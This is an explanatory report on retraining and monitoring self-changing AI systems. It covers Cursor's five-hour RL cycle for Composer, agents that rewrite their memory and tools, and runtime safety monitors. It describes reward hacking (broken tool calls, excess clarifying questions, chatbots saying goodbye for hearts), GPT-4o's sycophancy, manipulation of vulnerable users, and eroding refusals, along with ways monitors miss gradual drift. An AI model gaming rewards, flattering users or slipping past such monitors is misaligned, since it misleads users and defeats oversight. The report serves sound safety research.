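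Medical software must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has no equivalent exception, so an update that the AI Act allows may still need a new assessment as a medical device. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell models that do not change. The reform would add change control plans to that regulation as well, but only for changes that a manufacturer can predict when applying.

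Article 72 covers monitoring after release, and AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, explains it in a practical guide. Providers must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. They need a written monitoring plan, and where relevant they must study how the system interacts with other AI systems. A manufacturer that already monitors a product under medical device law can add these elements to its existing plan. The guide recommends measuring indicators and sending automatic alerts when they cross their thresholds. For a warning score, those indicators would have to include which patients received treatment, since outcomes alone could mislead the provider.

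The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

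## A coding assistant retrained on its users every few hours

A manufacturer with an FDA change control plan lists its changes in advance and tests each one against fixed pass marks. The company behind the code editor Cursor can release a retrained version of its model, Composer, every five hours. Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry out a task a programmer describes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company retrains Composer on the reactions of people using it.

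Cursor uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model's actions more likely if they earn a high reward and less likely if they earn a low one. Most of this training takes place in simulated coding sessions. A simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer well but not the programmer, so Cursor also trains the model on real sessions. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, explains that the model must already be good at this stage, because people would stop using a bad one and give no feedback.

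Cursor became Grok Build in November 2026, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor's product page, *Composer*, still features the method, and the model has reached version 2.5.

### The five-hour cycle

1. Cursor serves the current version to users, and its software records how they respond.
2. The software collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from these sessions and turns the users' reactions into rewards. Cassano describes looking for places where the user was "happy or sad" about a response.
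3. The training program calculates how to change the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. The new version goes through regression tests, which check that it has not become worse. One of them, CursorBench, uses tasks from the daily work of Cursor's engineers. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, with a request of only 390 characters to go on.
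5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

The retraining cycle is short because users' reactions to one version of the model are a poor guide to improving a different one. Training on old reactions can push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh reactions are noisy, so each update needs a large number of them. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and the software can compare the attempts, but a real user sees only one attempt, and a bad one wastes that person's time. Cassano expects the cycle to lengthen eventually, since an agent that works alone for hours gets its user's feedback only at the end.

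Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different groups of users (an A/B test). Edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the wait for a response fell by 10.3%. These are Cursor's own figures, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample size, margin of error or test length. The first two measures also resemble the reactions that Cursor rewards, so they are better evidence that the training worked as designed than that the code improved.

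No single version of Composer lasts long enough for a long trial. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's researchers tested each new model for their social chatbots on live users for seven days. Composer could go through 33 versions in that time. Cursor could still compare the whole series of versions with a frozen copy.

### Tab, an earlier model with a shorter cycle

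Cursor first used live retraining on Tab, a smaller model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

They explain the reward with a simplified example. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, while showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

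0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion therefore pays only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected far fewer. The acceptance rate alone would not show this, because a model could raise it by suggesting only the most obvious edits.

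Tab's designers deliberately gave silence a reward of zero. Composer's training accidentally gave the model two similar ways to avoid a bad reward.

### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing *tool calls*, which are instructions in a fixed format. Cursor's software originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer produced invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because these attempts never received a negative reward.

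Training can make broken calls more likely without ever rewarding them. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task 30% of the time. The reward for a proper attempt then averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so training makes proper attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 100%, broken calls become more likely. On tasks with an 80% success rate, the reward for a proper attempt averages 0.6, so training makes proper attempts more likely and broken calls rarer.

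Jackson and colleagues do not say which measurement revealed the problem. The share of tool calls that failed would have revealed it, especially if compared between hard and easy tasks. Anyone counting the failures would have needed the raw sessions, because the training data no longer contained broken calls. A rise in the number of discarded examples would have been another clue.

Cursor corrected the reward by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples. In the calculation above, a broken call would now earn −1, worse than the −0.4 for a proper attempt.

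### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits. A risky edit could bring a penalty, but a clarifying question could not, because it contained no code to judge, so Composer began to ask questions when an edit was risky. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward kept favoring questions no matter how rarely the model edited. Jackson and colleagues write that the editing rate would have fallen steeply if they had not intervened.

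They discovered the problem by monitoring the percentage of responses that contained edits. They then changed the reward to stabilise that percentage, though they have not published the new formula.

A monitor that measured only the quality of edits could have missed this failure. In the invented example below, users make 60 easy requests and 40 risky ones. Edits for easy requests stay in the code 90% of the time, and edits for risky requests stay 50% of the time.

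| | Composer always edits | Composer asks about every risky request |
|---|---|---|
| Edits made | 100 | 60 |
| Edits that stay in the code | 74 | 54 |
| Share of edits that stay | 74% | 90% |

The share of edits that stay has gone up while users get less done. Cursor's 2.28% figure would therefore be more informative if the company had also published the editing rate.

Regression tests can also miss bio-creep, which could happen much faster here than with medical updates. If each version edited 0.5% less often than the one before, the editing rate would be about 15% lower after a week of five-hour cycles. A chart of the editing rate over many versions shows such a trend.

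The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes separate tests for ambiguous requests and for questions the model should answer without editing the code. A model that never edited anything would do well on the test for unwanted edits, so that test needs to be paired with a measure of useful edits. The report also describes habits that emerged during simulated training, such as writing long chains of reasoning into code comments or using no tool except the terminal. The team watches for such habits and adds rewards or penalties as needed, so someone has to notice each habit before the team can correct it.

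### Do real users make exploitation harder?

A model is *reward hacking* when it earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases this risk, because a model can exploit any weakness in how the software collects reactions and turns them into rewards. But they argue that exploitation is harder to sustain with real users, because people with work to do are less forgiving than a simulator that only records a higher score. They write that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model "by definition".

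In both of Composer's failures, the reward did not capture what users wanted. Users may well have disliked the broken tool calls, but Cursor's software discarded those examples. Jackson and colleagues credit their own monitoring with discovering the problem with the clarifying questions.

Some evidence supports Cursor's position. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares training a video recommender on scores from a *reward model*, a second model that rates the recommender's output, with training it on viewers' actual reactions. Watch time rose by 0.537% with the reward model and 0.610% with real reactions. The report argues that real reactions reduce reward hacking because there is no reward model to exploit. Using them removes one source of error, but the experiment measured watch time, not reward hacking.

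A live test at Meta is stronger evidence against the claim. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot partly on the predicted chance that a user would react to a response with a heart emoji ("Love"). They then compared three versions, each on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on Love in training | Change in Love reactions | Responses containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
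|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so training made the model more likely to say goodbye. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even when the user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Yet the version with the most obvious reward hacking received the most hearts. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so the signal contained almost no information about annoyed users.

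Nie and colleagues found that people tend to give a thumbs-up to a chatbot's concrete answer but not to the clarifying question that came before it. A model trained to earn thumbs-up would therefore ask too few questions, the opposite of Composer's failure. Nie's team concluded that such signals were unsuitable as direct rewards and used them only to help choose training examples.

Nie and colleagues also learned from one release that they could detect reward hacking by comparing two win rates, which measure how often their reward model scored the new version above the old one. The win rate was 70.7% on conversations from the public, well above the usual range, but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testers. In the live trial, a measure of how much people used the chatbot fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning.

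Both Meta teams trained on predicted reactions. Cursor trains on actual reactions, which may avoid some of these problems but would not help with users who like being misled. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes experiments with simulated users in which models learned to manipulate the 2% of users who were vulnerable and behave well with everyone else. Average satisfaction would be a poor way to detect this manipulation.

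Programmers can spot an assistant's failures more easily than most users because they can run the code. Cursor's claim is therefore convincing for failures that interrupt their work, but much weaker for faults they don't notice, such as a security hole in code that runs correctly, and for behaviour they enjoy.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI describes the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

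OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

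The automated tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, included a rule against sycophancy, but none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI released the new version because it gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions.

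| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The new instructions reduced the harm quickly while engineers prepared the slower rollback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that widespread complaints preceded the withdrawal. Users helped expose the fault, as Cursor's argument would predict, but their reactions had already helped cause it, and a user trial had favoured the release.

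OpenAI said it would now block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' judgement, and in some cases run an early trial with volunteers. In its earlier statement, the company had also said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it used feedback.

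People decided to release the GPT-4o update, and there was a clear earlier version to restore, whereas Composer's cycle is continuous. In the two days OpenAI needed to recognise its mistake, a five-hour cycle could produce nine more versions, each trained on reactions to the one before. If users rewarded flattery, each version might flatter them more. Engineers would then have to work out which version to restore and, as in the insurance office, correct the cause, which here is the reward.

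Expert testers could hardly examine a new version every five hours, but they could regularly compare the current version with a copy saved a month earlier, which would make a gradual change in tone easier to notice.

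## Agents that rewrite their own memory and tools

Cursor changes Composer by changing its weights, and each new version has to pass regression tests. A language-model agent can also change while its weights stay fixed, and then there may be no new version to test. At each step, the surrounding software gives the model text containing the user's request, general instructions, tool descriptions and any stored notes that seem relevant. The model's answer depends on all of this text, so new notes or tools can change what the agent does.

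Suppose a customer service agent saves a note on each conversation along with the customer's rating. After a few weeks, the notes show that refunds tend to earn high ratings, and the agent starts offering refunds to customers who never asked for one. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use a case like this to explain *misevolution*, their term for self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. They tested agents that changed their memory, tools, workflow or weights.

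### What happened when agents changed themselves

The table shows three of the experiments. For the last column, the researchers added a short instruction to the prompt, for example to treat memories as references and not as rules.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: coding strategies | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
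| Memory: notes on past cases | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

In the first experiment, a coding agent worked through a standard set of software bugs for three rounds and summarised the strategies that had helped. With those summaries in its prompt, it carried out 20.6% of harmful coding requests, up from 0.6%. These two measurements do not show whether the content of the strategies mattered or any long text about coding would have had the same effect.

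The second experiment gave seven models invented histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and the agent only offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Shao and colleagues wrote the histories for 40 test cases themselves, so the 71.8% figure measures how easily notes can mislead a model, not how often this happens in practice.

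They also let a customer service agent build up its own memory over 100 simulated conversations and tested it with ten requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By contrast, when a model trained itself for 200 steps on coding tasks it had invented, its safety declined gradually. A monitor that averages over many runs could detect the gradual decline, but it would be slow to notice a change caused by one bad memory.

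The workflow experiment started with an agent that answered each coding task in a single step. Software tried 20 rounds of changes and kept the workflow that solved the most tasks. This workflow wrote three answers and chose one, often the most detailed. Choosing this way can reduce refusals even if no single answer becomes less cautious. If each answer were a refusal 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the agent always chose a non-refusal when it had one, it would refuse 0.363³ = 4.8% of requests. Three attempts at the same request are more alike than independent attempts would be, so the calculation illustrates the mechanism but does not fully explain the result.

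To test tools, Shao and colleagues gave each agent two similar tasks. In one case, the agent wrote a tool to unpack an archive, then had to unpack a second archive that might contain a file path designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely (range 56% to 76%). In roughly half of these, the tool was faulty. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. Scanning new tools only when the agent saves them would therefore miss about half of the unsafe outcomes, and Shao and colleagues propose a second check at each reuse.

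### AgentGuard: from a log to a probability

An agent's stored notes are free text, and a note that looks harmless, such as one about refunds, can have bad effects. A monitor can watch the agent's actions instead of its notes. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes software that learns a model of an agent's behaviour while the agent works and uses that model to calculate how likely the agent is to succeed. The paper's example is RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs with 14 tools.

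1. The monitor logs each tool call and its result.
2. It translates the log into *states*, which a developer has defined in advance. RepairAgent's include "collect information", "try to fix the bug", "fix succeeded" and "fix failed".
3. It counts what followed each action. If C(s, a) is the number of times the agent used tool a in state s, and C(s, a, s′) the number of times this led to state s′, the estimated probability is C(s, a, s′) / C(s, a).
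4. The states, tools and probabilities form a *Markov decision process*. This is a model in which the agent chooses an action and chance decides the result, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action.
5. A program called Storm performs *probabilistic model checking*. It solves equations for the probability of reaching a given state, whereas DeltaIoT's software estimated such probabilities from random simulations.
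6. If a result crosses a limit, the monitor alerts a person or triggers an automatic response, such as ending the run.

A small example needs only three states: Working, Fixed and Failed. Suppose the log contains these counts for an agent in the Working state.

| Tool | Times used | Led to Fixed | Led to Failed | Stayed in Working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test a patch | 200 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Search the code | 200 | 0 | 20 | 180 |

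Let x be the probability of eventually reaching Fixed. If the agent always tests patches, it succeeds at once 30% of the time and is back where it started 50% of the time, so

x = 0.3 + 0.5x,

which gives x = 60%. Searching first would give 0.9 × 60% = 54%, so 60% is the best the agent can do. Koohestani calls this quantity P_max and suggests intervening when it is low. A second quantity, E_min, is the smallest expected number of steps to the end of a run. Here it is 2, and he suggests that a very high value points to a loop.

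### A best case can hide a bad habit

P_max assumes that the agent always picks the best tool. In the example, the real agent used the two tools equally often, which gives

x = 0.5(0.3 + 0.5x) + 0.5(0.9x),

or 50%. Now suppose a misleading note in its memory persuades the agent to search the code 90% of the time. Its chance of success falls to 21%, and the average run grows from 3.3 steps to 7.1. But each tool still works as well as before, so P_max stays at 60% and E_min at 2. A monitor that used only these two numbers would miss the change, and changes in an agent's choices are just what a new memory is likely to cause.

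The log already records how often the agent chooses each action. Koohestani mentions that, after forming a hypothesis, RepairAgent might search the code 75% of the time and look for similar function calls the other 25%. Including such frequencies in the calculation would give the agent's actual chance of success. P_max would still be useful, because a large gap between it and the actual chance indicates poor choices, while a fall in both indicates that the tools or tasks have changed.

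AgentGuard is a proof of concept. Koohestani shows how to connect it to RepairAgent but reports no detection rate, false-alarm rate or delay. AgentGuard also depends on a developer's list of states, which may no longer fit the agent's behavior once the agent invents a new way of working.

*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) learns the states from the log. It builds a decision tree from questions such as "Has the agent written a file yet?", choosing those that best predict which tool the agent will use next. This needs no labels, but two situations with the same next tool can end up in the same state even if one is much more dangerous.

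TriCEGAR can also raise an alarm about unusual runs. It adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the first k steps and compares the total ℓ_k with earlier runs at the same point. The alarm rule is

ℓ_k < μ_k − zσ_k,

where μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of the earlier totals and z sets the strictness. In a test with 1,000 normal and 1,000 altered logs of file operations, it detected runs of abnormal length and runs with an abnormal balance of reading and writing. Koohestani and colleagues report many false alarms for the second kind, without giving a rate, and have not finished the step that should refine the states to reduce them.

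The rule works especially poorly for agents that write tools. The model assigns zero probability to any step it has never seen, so a single use of a new tool reduces the probability of the whole run to zero. An operator would get an alarm whenever an agent used a new tool, whether the tool was useful or harmful.

### Predicting unsafe behaviour in a household agent

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) is closely related to AgentGuard and has been evaluated more fully. It learns a *Markov chain* whose probabilities reflect the agent's usual choices instead of leaving those choices open. The monitor intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. It can stop the agent or add a warning to the prompt so that the agent reconsiders. For instance, it might warn an agent that is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on.

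The test used a simulated household agent and 30 recorded runs per task.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

At the strictest threshold, stopping the agent reduced unsafe runs by 38 percentage points but also reduced completed tasks by 49, so more than half of the stopped runs would probably have ended well. Warnings prevented fewer unsafe runs but reduced completed tasks by only 12 points. As with the F-15's limiter, false alarms do less harm when the response is mild.

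Wang, Poskitt and colleagues measured false alarms in a driving simulator where the controller was not a language model. On safe drives, the false-alarm rate was 0% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. At 0.3, the monitor still gave a warning before every violation, but the warnings came between 15.84 and 0.01 seconds ahead, and the shortest was too late to be useful.

ProbGuard learns its Markov chain before release and never updates it. It can therefore calculate every state's risk in advance and look it up in under 50 milliseconds, whereas a fresh calculation takes about 430. But if the household agent rewrote its memory, the chain would still describe the agent's old behavior. AgentGuard avoids this problem by continuing to learn, but it has to repeat the calculation.

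### Few observations, or old ones

All these monitors treat probabilities estimated from counts as if they were exact. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with an interval and reports the highest risk that fits all the intervals. In a typical test, with one robot tracking another, a monitor based on single estimates understated the risk in almost half the cases, while the interval monitor almost never did. On a similar test, the interval monitor took 20 milliseconds per risk estimate, compared with 1.8 for the single-estimate monitor.

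Suppose the repair agent has tested only 20 patches, of which 6 fixed the bug and 4 ended in failure. The estimate of P_max is again 60%, but with ordinary 95% intervals for the two probabilities, it could be anywhere from about 26% to 87%. After 2,000 tests with the same proportions, the range would be 56% to 64%. If the operator requires at least a 50% chance of success, a monitor that uses only the single estimate raises no alarm in either case, while a cautious monitor raises one after 20 tests but not after 2,000.

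Such an alarm may only mean that there is too little evidence. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor with a separate verdict for inconclusive records. When an agent violates a rule, the monitor pauses it, reverses its action or calls a person. When the record is inconclusive, the monitor adds one to a counter so that an operator can track the uncertainty.

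Self-modification makes the problem worse because observations from before a change may no longer apply. As with the image classifier's running average, a long good record hides a recent decline, while a short window gives only a rough estimate. Skurka and colleagues give new data more weight when it conflicts with the current interval, which helps, but their proof that the intervals converge on the true probabilities assumes those probabilities stay constant. They tested the method on simulated aircraft and robots and on a board game, not on language-model agents.

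A monitor could use the log of the agent's own changes. When the agent saves a new tool or strategy, the monitor can widen its intervals for the affected actions without waiting for results to get worse.

### Watching several measurements together

Another approach needs no model of states. Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, tracks about 15 measurements, such as response time, cost, harmful output and user feedback. The method first converts each measurement m into

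z = (m − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over a recent window, by default 80 values. It combines the results into five scores, for capability, robustness, safety, interaction with people, and economic impact. Each score S then has a moving average

θ(t) = λS(t) + (1 − λ)θ(t − 1),

with λ = 0.25. The monitor raises an alarm when S is more than k recent standard deviations away from θ.

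A second test looks for unusual combinations. It puts the five scores in a list **S**, with average **μ**, and calculates the squared *Mahalanobis distance*

D² = (**S** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**S** − **μ**).

Σ records how much each score varies and how the scores vary together. With five scores, raising an alarm when D² exceeds 15.1 should give a false alarm rate of about 1% if the scores follow a normal distribution.

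For example, suppose two scores, efficiency and safety, usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, D² is 2.5, well under the limit of 9.2 for two scores. If efficiency is 1.5 above and safety 1.5 below, D² is 22.5, far over the limit. Neither score is unusual on its own, but an agent that suddenly becomes more efficient and less safe deserves attention.

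Shukla compared the combined method with its parts in simulated office tasks in which agents began to depart from their instructions.

| Method | Detection delay | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | 12.3 s | 4.5% |
| Moving averages only | 9.8 s | 2.8% |
| Joint test only | 10.1 s | 3.1% |
| Both | 5.6 s | 0.9% |

When the monitors were set to detect 95% of anomalies of all kinds, the combined method had a false-alarm rate of 7.5%, compared with 18.6% for fixed limits. The ranking is consistent, but the size of the benefit is less certain. Shukla writes that the combined method was 1.6 to 3.3 seconds faster than moving averages alone, but the figures in the table differ by 4.2 seconds.

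Moving averages also adapt to slow decline. Suppose, leaving out the first conversion for simplicity, that an agent's success rate falls by 0.1 percentage points at every step. With λ = 0.25, the moving average settles 0.3 points above the current rate. The success rate could then fall from 90% to 60% in 300 steps without the gap growing. The rolling window in the first conversion drops the old level in the same way. This is another case of bio-creep, and the remedy is again to keep a fixed reference from a period when people had checked the agent's work.

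Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, propose two layers for a different purpose, helping a human operator decide whether to trust an output. The first detects inputs unlike those the agent learned from. The second shows some of the agent's internal workings so that the operator can distinguish a failure from a successful adaptation. Detecting novelty was not enough to make this distinction for the F-15's monitors either. The proposal is conceptual, and its first layer would not catch every misevolution. For example, if an agent's notes now make it answer questions about late parcels with refunds, the first layer would not flag such a question, because it is an ordinary input.

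### Language models as monitors

Many failures are hard to express as counts or rules. For example, whether a refund was reasonable depends on what the customer wrote, so a second language model can read the conversation and judge the refund. Shao and colleagues proposed a check on reused tools that would work this way, but they did not test it.

The number of tokens the second model processes depends on how often it reads the run. If a run has 100 steps and each adds 500 tokens, reading it once at the end takes 50,000 tokens. Rereading everything after each step takes about 2.5 million, unless the software can reuse earlier work. Reading only at the end uses fewer tokens but cannot prevent any action in the run, so an operator might reserve step-by-step checks for actions that are hard to undo.

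Accuracy depends heavily on the instructions. In another of Shao and colleagues' experiments, agents had to decide whether to turn public software projects into tools. The researchers had hidden malicious code in 371 samples, and the best model refused 7.28% of them. When instructed to assess each project's safety first, the same model refused 69.0%, which still let almost a third of the malicious samples through. These rates do not show how many harmless projects the model would reject.

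A language model may also give different verdicts on the same case. Asking it three times and taking the majority verdict helps if its errors are random. A judge that detects 70% of bad tools would then detect 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 78% of them, using three times as many model calls. Repetition doesn't help if the judge always misses the same 30%.

Errors that a judge shares with the monitored agent are harder to deal with. If an agent misses a flaw in 10% of its tools and a judge independently misses 10% of flaws, both miss the same flaw in 1% of tools. If the judge has exactly the agent's blind spots, that figure rises to 10%, because the judge catches nothing the agent missed. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper bound on the probability that an agent breaks a security policy when its checks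 can fail. The bound holds however strongly the errors are correlated, so in this example it could not be based on the 1% figure, which requires independent errors.

In Shao and colleagues' experiment on reused tools, Gemini-2.5-Pro was both the judge and one of the eight models tested, and it had the lowest unsafe rate, at 56%. In their experiment with invented histories, where a person also judged the responses, it was the most susceptible of the seven models. The tasks were different, so this does not prove bias, but it does show why a judge should come from a different model family and why people should check a sample of its verdicts.

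### Measurements from agents in use

Evidence from agents doing real work is scarce. Shukla collected 8,400 events over two weeks from an assistant that office workers were using. Two people marked the anomalies independently and agreed well (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). Shukla gives no separate detection or false-alarm figures for these events. If the simulated false-alarm rate of 0.9% applied to each event, the operator would get about 76 false alarms in the two weeks, or about five a day. At 7.5%, the operator would get 45 a day.

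Most figures from 2026 come from benchmarks. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study by Katsaros that replayed recorded agent runs through a rule-based monitor. Rules that weren't written for the particular task raised an alarm on 29.3% of the harmless runs. At that rate, a company whose agent completed 1,000 harmless tasks a day would have to investigate 293 false alarms daily, so the rules would need tailoring to each task before anyone could act on the alarms.

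## How monitors themselves are tested

A false-alarm rate measures how often a monitor raises false alarms, not how much harm they do. With an office assistant, a false alarm may waste a few minutes of someone's time, while with a robot it may lead to an abandoned delivery or a sudden stop in traffic. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) therefore score a monitor by its effect on the whole system.

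### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Testers give each run one score for safety and another for how much of its task the system completes. They then make three comparisons.

- *Safety gain* is the safety score with the monitor minus the safety score without it.
- *Residual hazard* is the safety score of a system that never misreads its surroundings minus the safety score with the monitor.
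- *Availability cost* is the task score without the monitor minus the task score with it.

Suppose testers simulate 100 trips by a delivery robot, each with and without a monitor that can stop the robot. With perfect perception, every trip would be safe.

| Trips | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Delivery | Delivery |
| 15 | Delivery | Needless stop |
| 9 | Collision | Stop in time |
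| 5 | Collision | Collision |
| 1 | Delivery | Needless stop that causes a collision |

Without the monitor, 86 trips are safe. With it, 94 are safe, so the safety gain is 8 points and the residual hazard is 6. These two always add up to the hazard without a monitor, here 14 points. The monitor prevents 9 collisions but causes one, so counting only the prevented collisions would overstate the safety gain. Deliveries fall from 86 to 70, an availability cost of 16 points.

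Guérin and colleagues showed how much the choice of score matters. In a driving simulator, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while faults such as smoke, rain or missing pixels degraded the camera image. The monitor stopped the car when the image lost contrast or when detections in successive frames were inconsistent. In a second test, a drone's model proposed places for an emergency landing, and the monitor could reject those it judged unsafe.

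| Test | What the testers scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Errors in single images | 18.7% | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| Car | Accidents and driving time | 7.5% | 7.5% | 80.0% |
| Drone | Unsafe places rejected | 80.5% | 19.5% | – |
| Drone | Safety of the final choice | 10.8% | 21.2% | – |

The car's monitor did well when tested on single images but prevented only half of the accidents. It also cut availability by 80%, because one alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. The drone's monitor sometimes rejected the only good landing place, so the drone had to open its parachute wherever it was.

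### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Many monitors look for inputs unlike the training data, which engineers call *out-of-distribution* inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that testers should measure whether a monitor detects the model's wrong outputs rather than whether it detects these inputs.

One of their classifiers was right on 93.7% of ordinary photographs and 80.4% of moderately brightened ones. Suppose it receives 1,000 of each. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would reject all the brightened photographs and accept all the ordinary ones. The detector would stop 196 errors, but it would also reject 804 correct answers and let 63 errors through.

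Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images in 54 combinations of images and classifiers. When the unfamiliar images showed things outside the classifier's classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. It missed more when the images were distorted or designed to deceive. Six real monitors also ranked differently depending on whether the test counted unfamiliar images or errors, so a buyer who relied on how well monitors caught unfamiliar images could choose the wrong one.

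In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks that the aircraft's position and angle are normal for a landing. The second compares image properties such as brightness with those of the training images, and the third looks for unusual signals inside the network.

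| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Signals inside the network | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The monitors complement each other and together catch about half of the errors. But they also reject about three correct results for every error they catch, which Dario and colleagues think makes availability too low for safety-critical use.

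With the strongest image noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The image-properties monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every image, which has the same effect as switching the network off. The monitor inside the network caught errors on only 4.7% of the images, probably because the noise disturbed the signals it relies on.

Unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect when they resemble the training data. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 photographs from the ImageNet validation set that are labelled as one of its 1,000 classes but belong to none. When thresholds were set so that detectors correctly identified 95% of either the familiar or the unfamiliar images, every detector misidentified at least 51% of the other group. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the detection of unfamiliar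 images and ordinary classification mistakes together. Adding an unfamiliarity score to the classifier's confidence helped with images very different from the training data, but hardly at all with similar ones.

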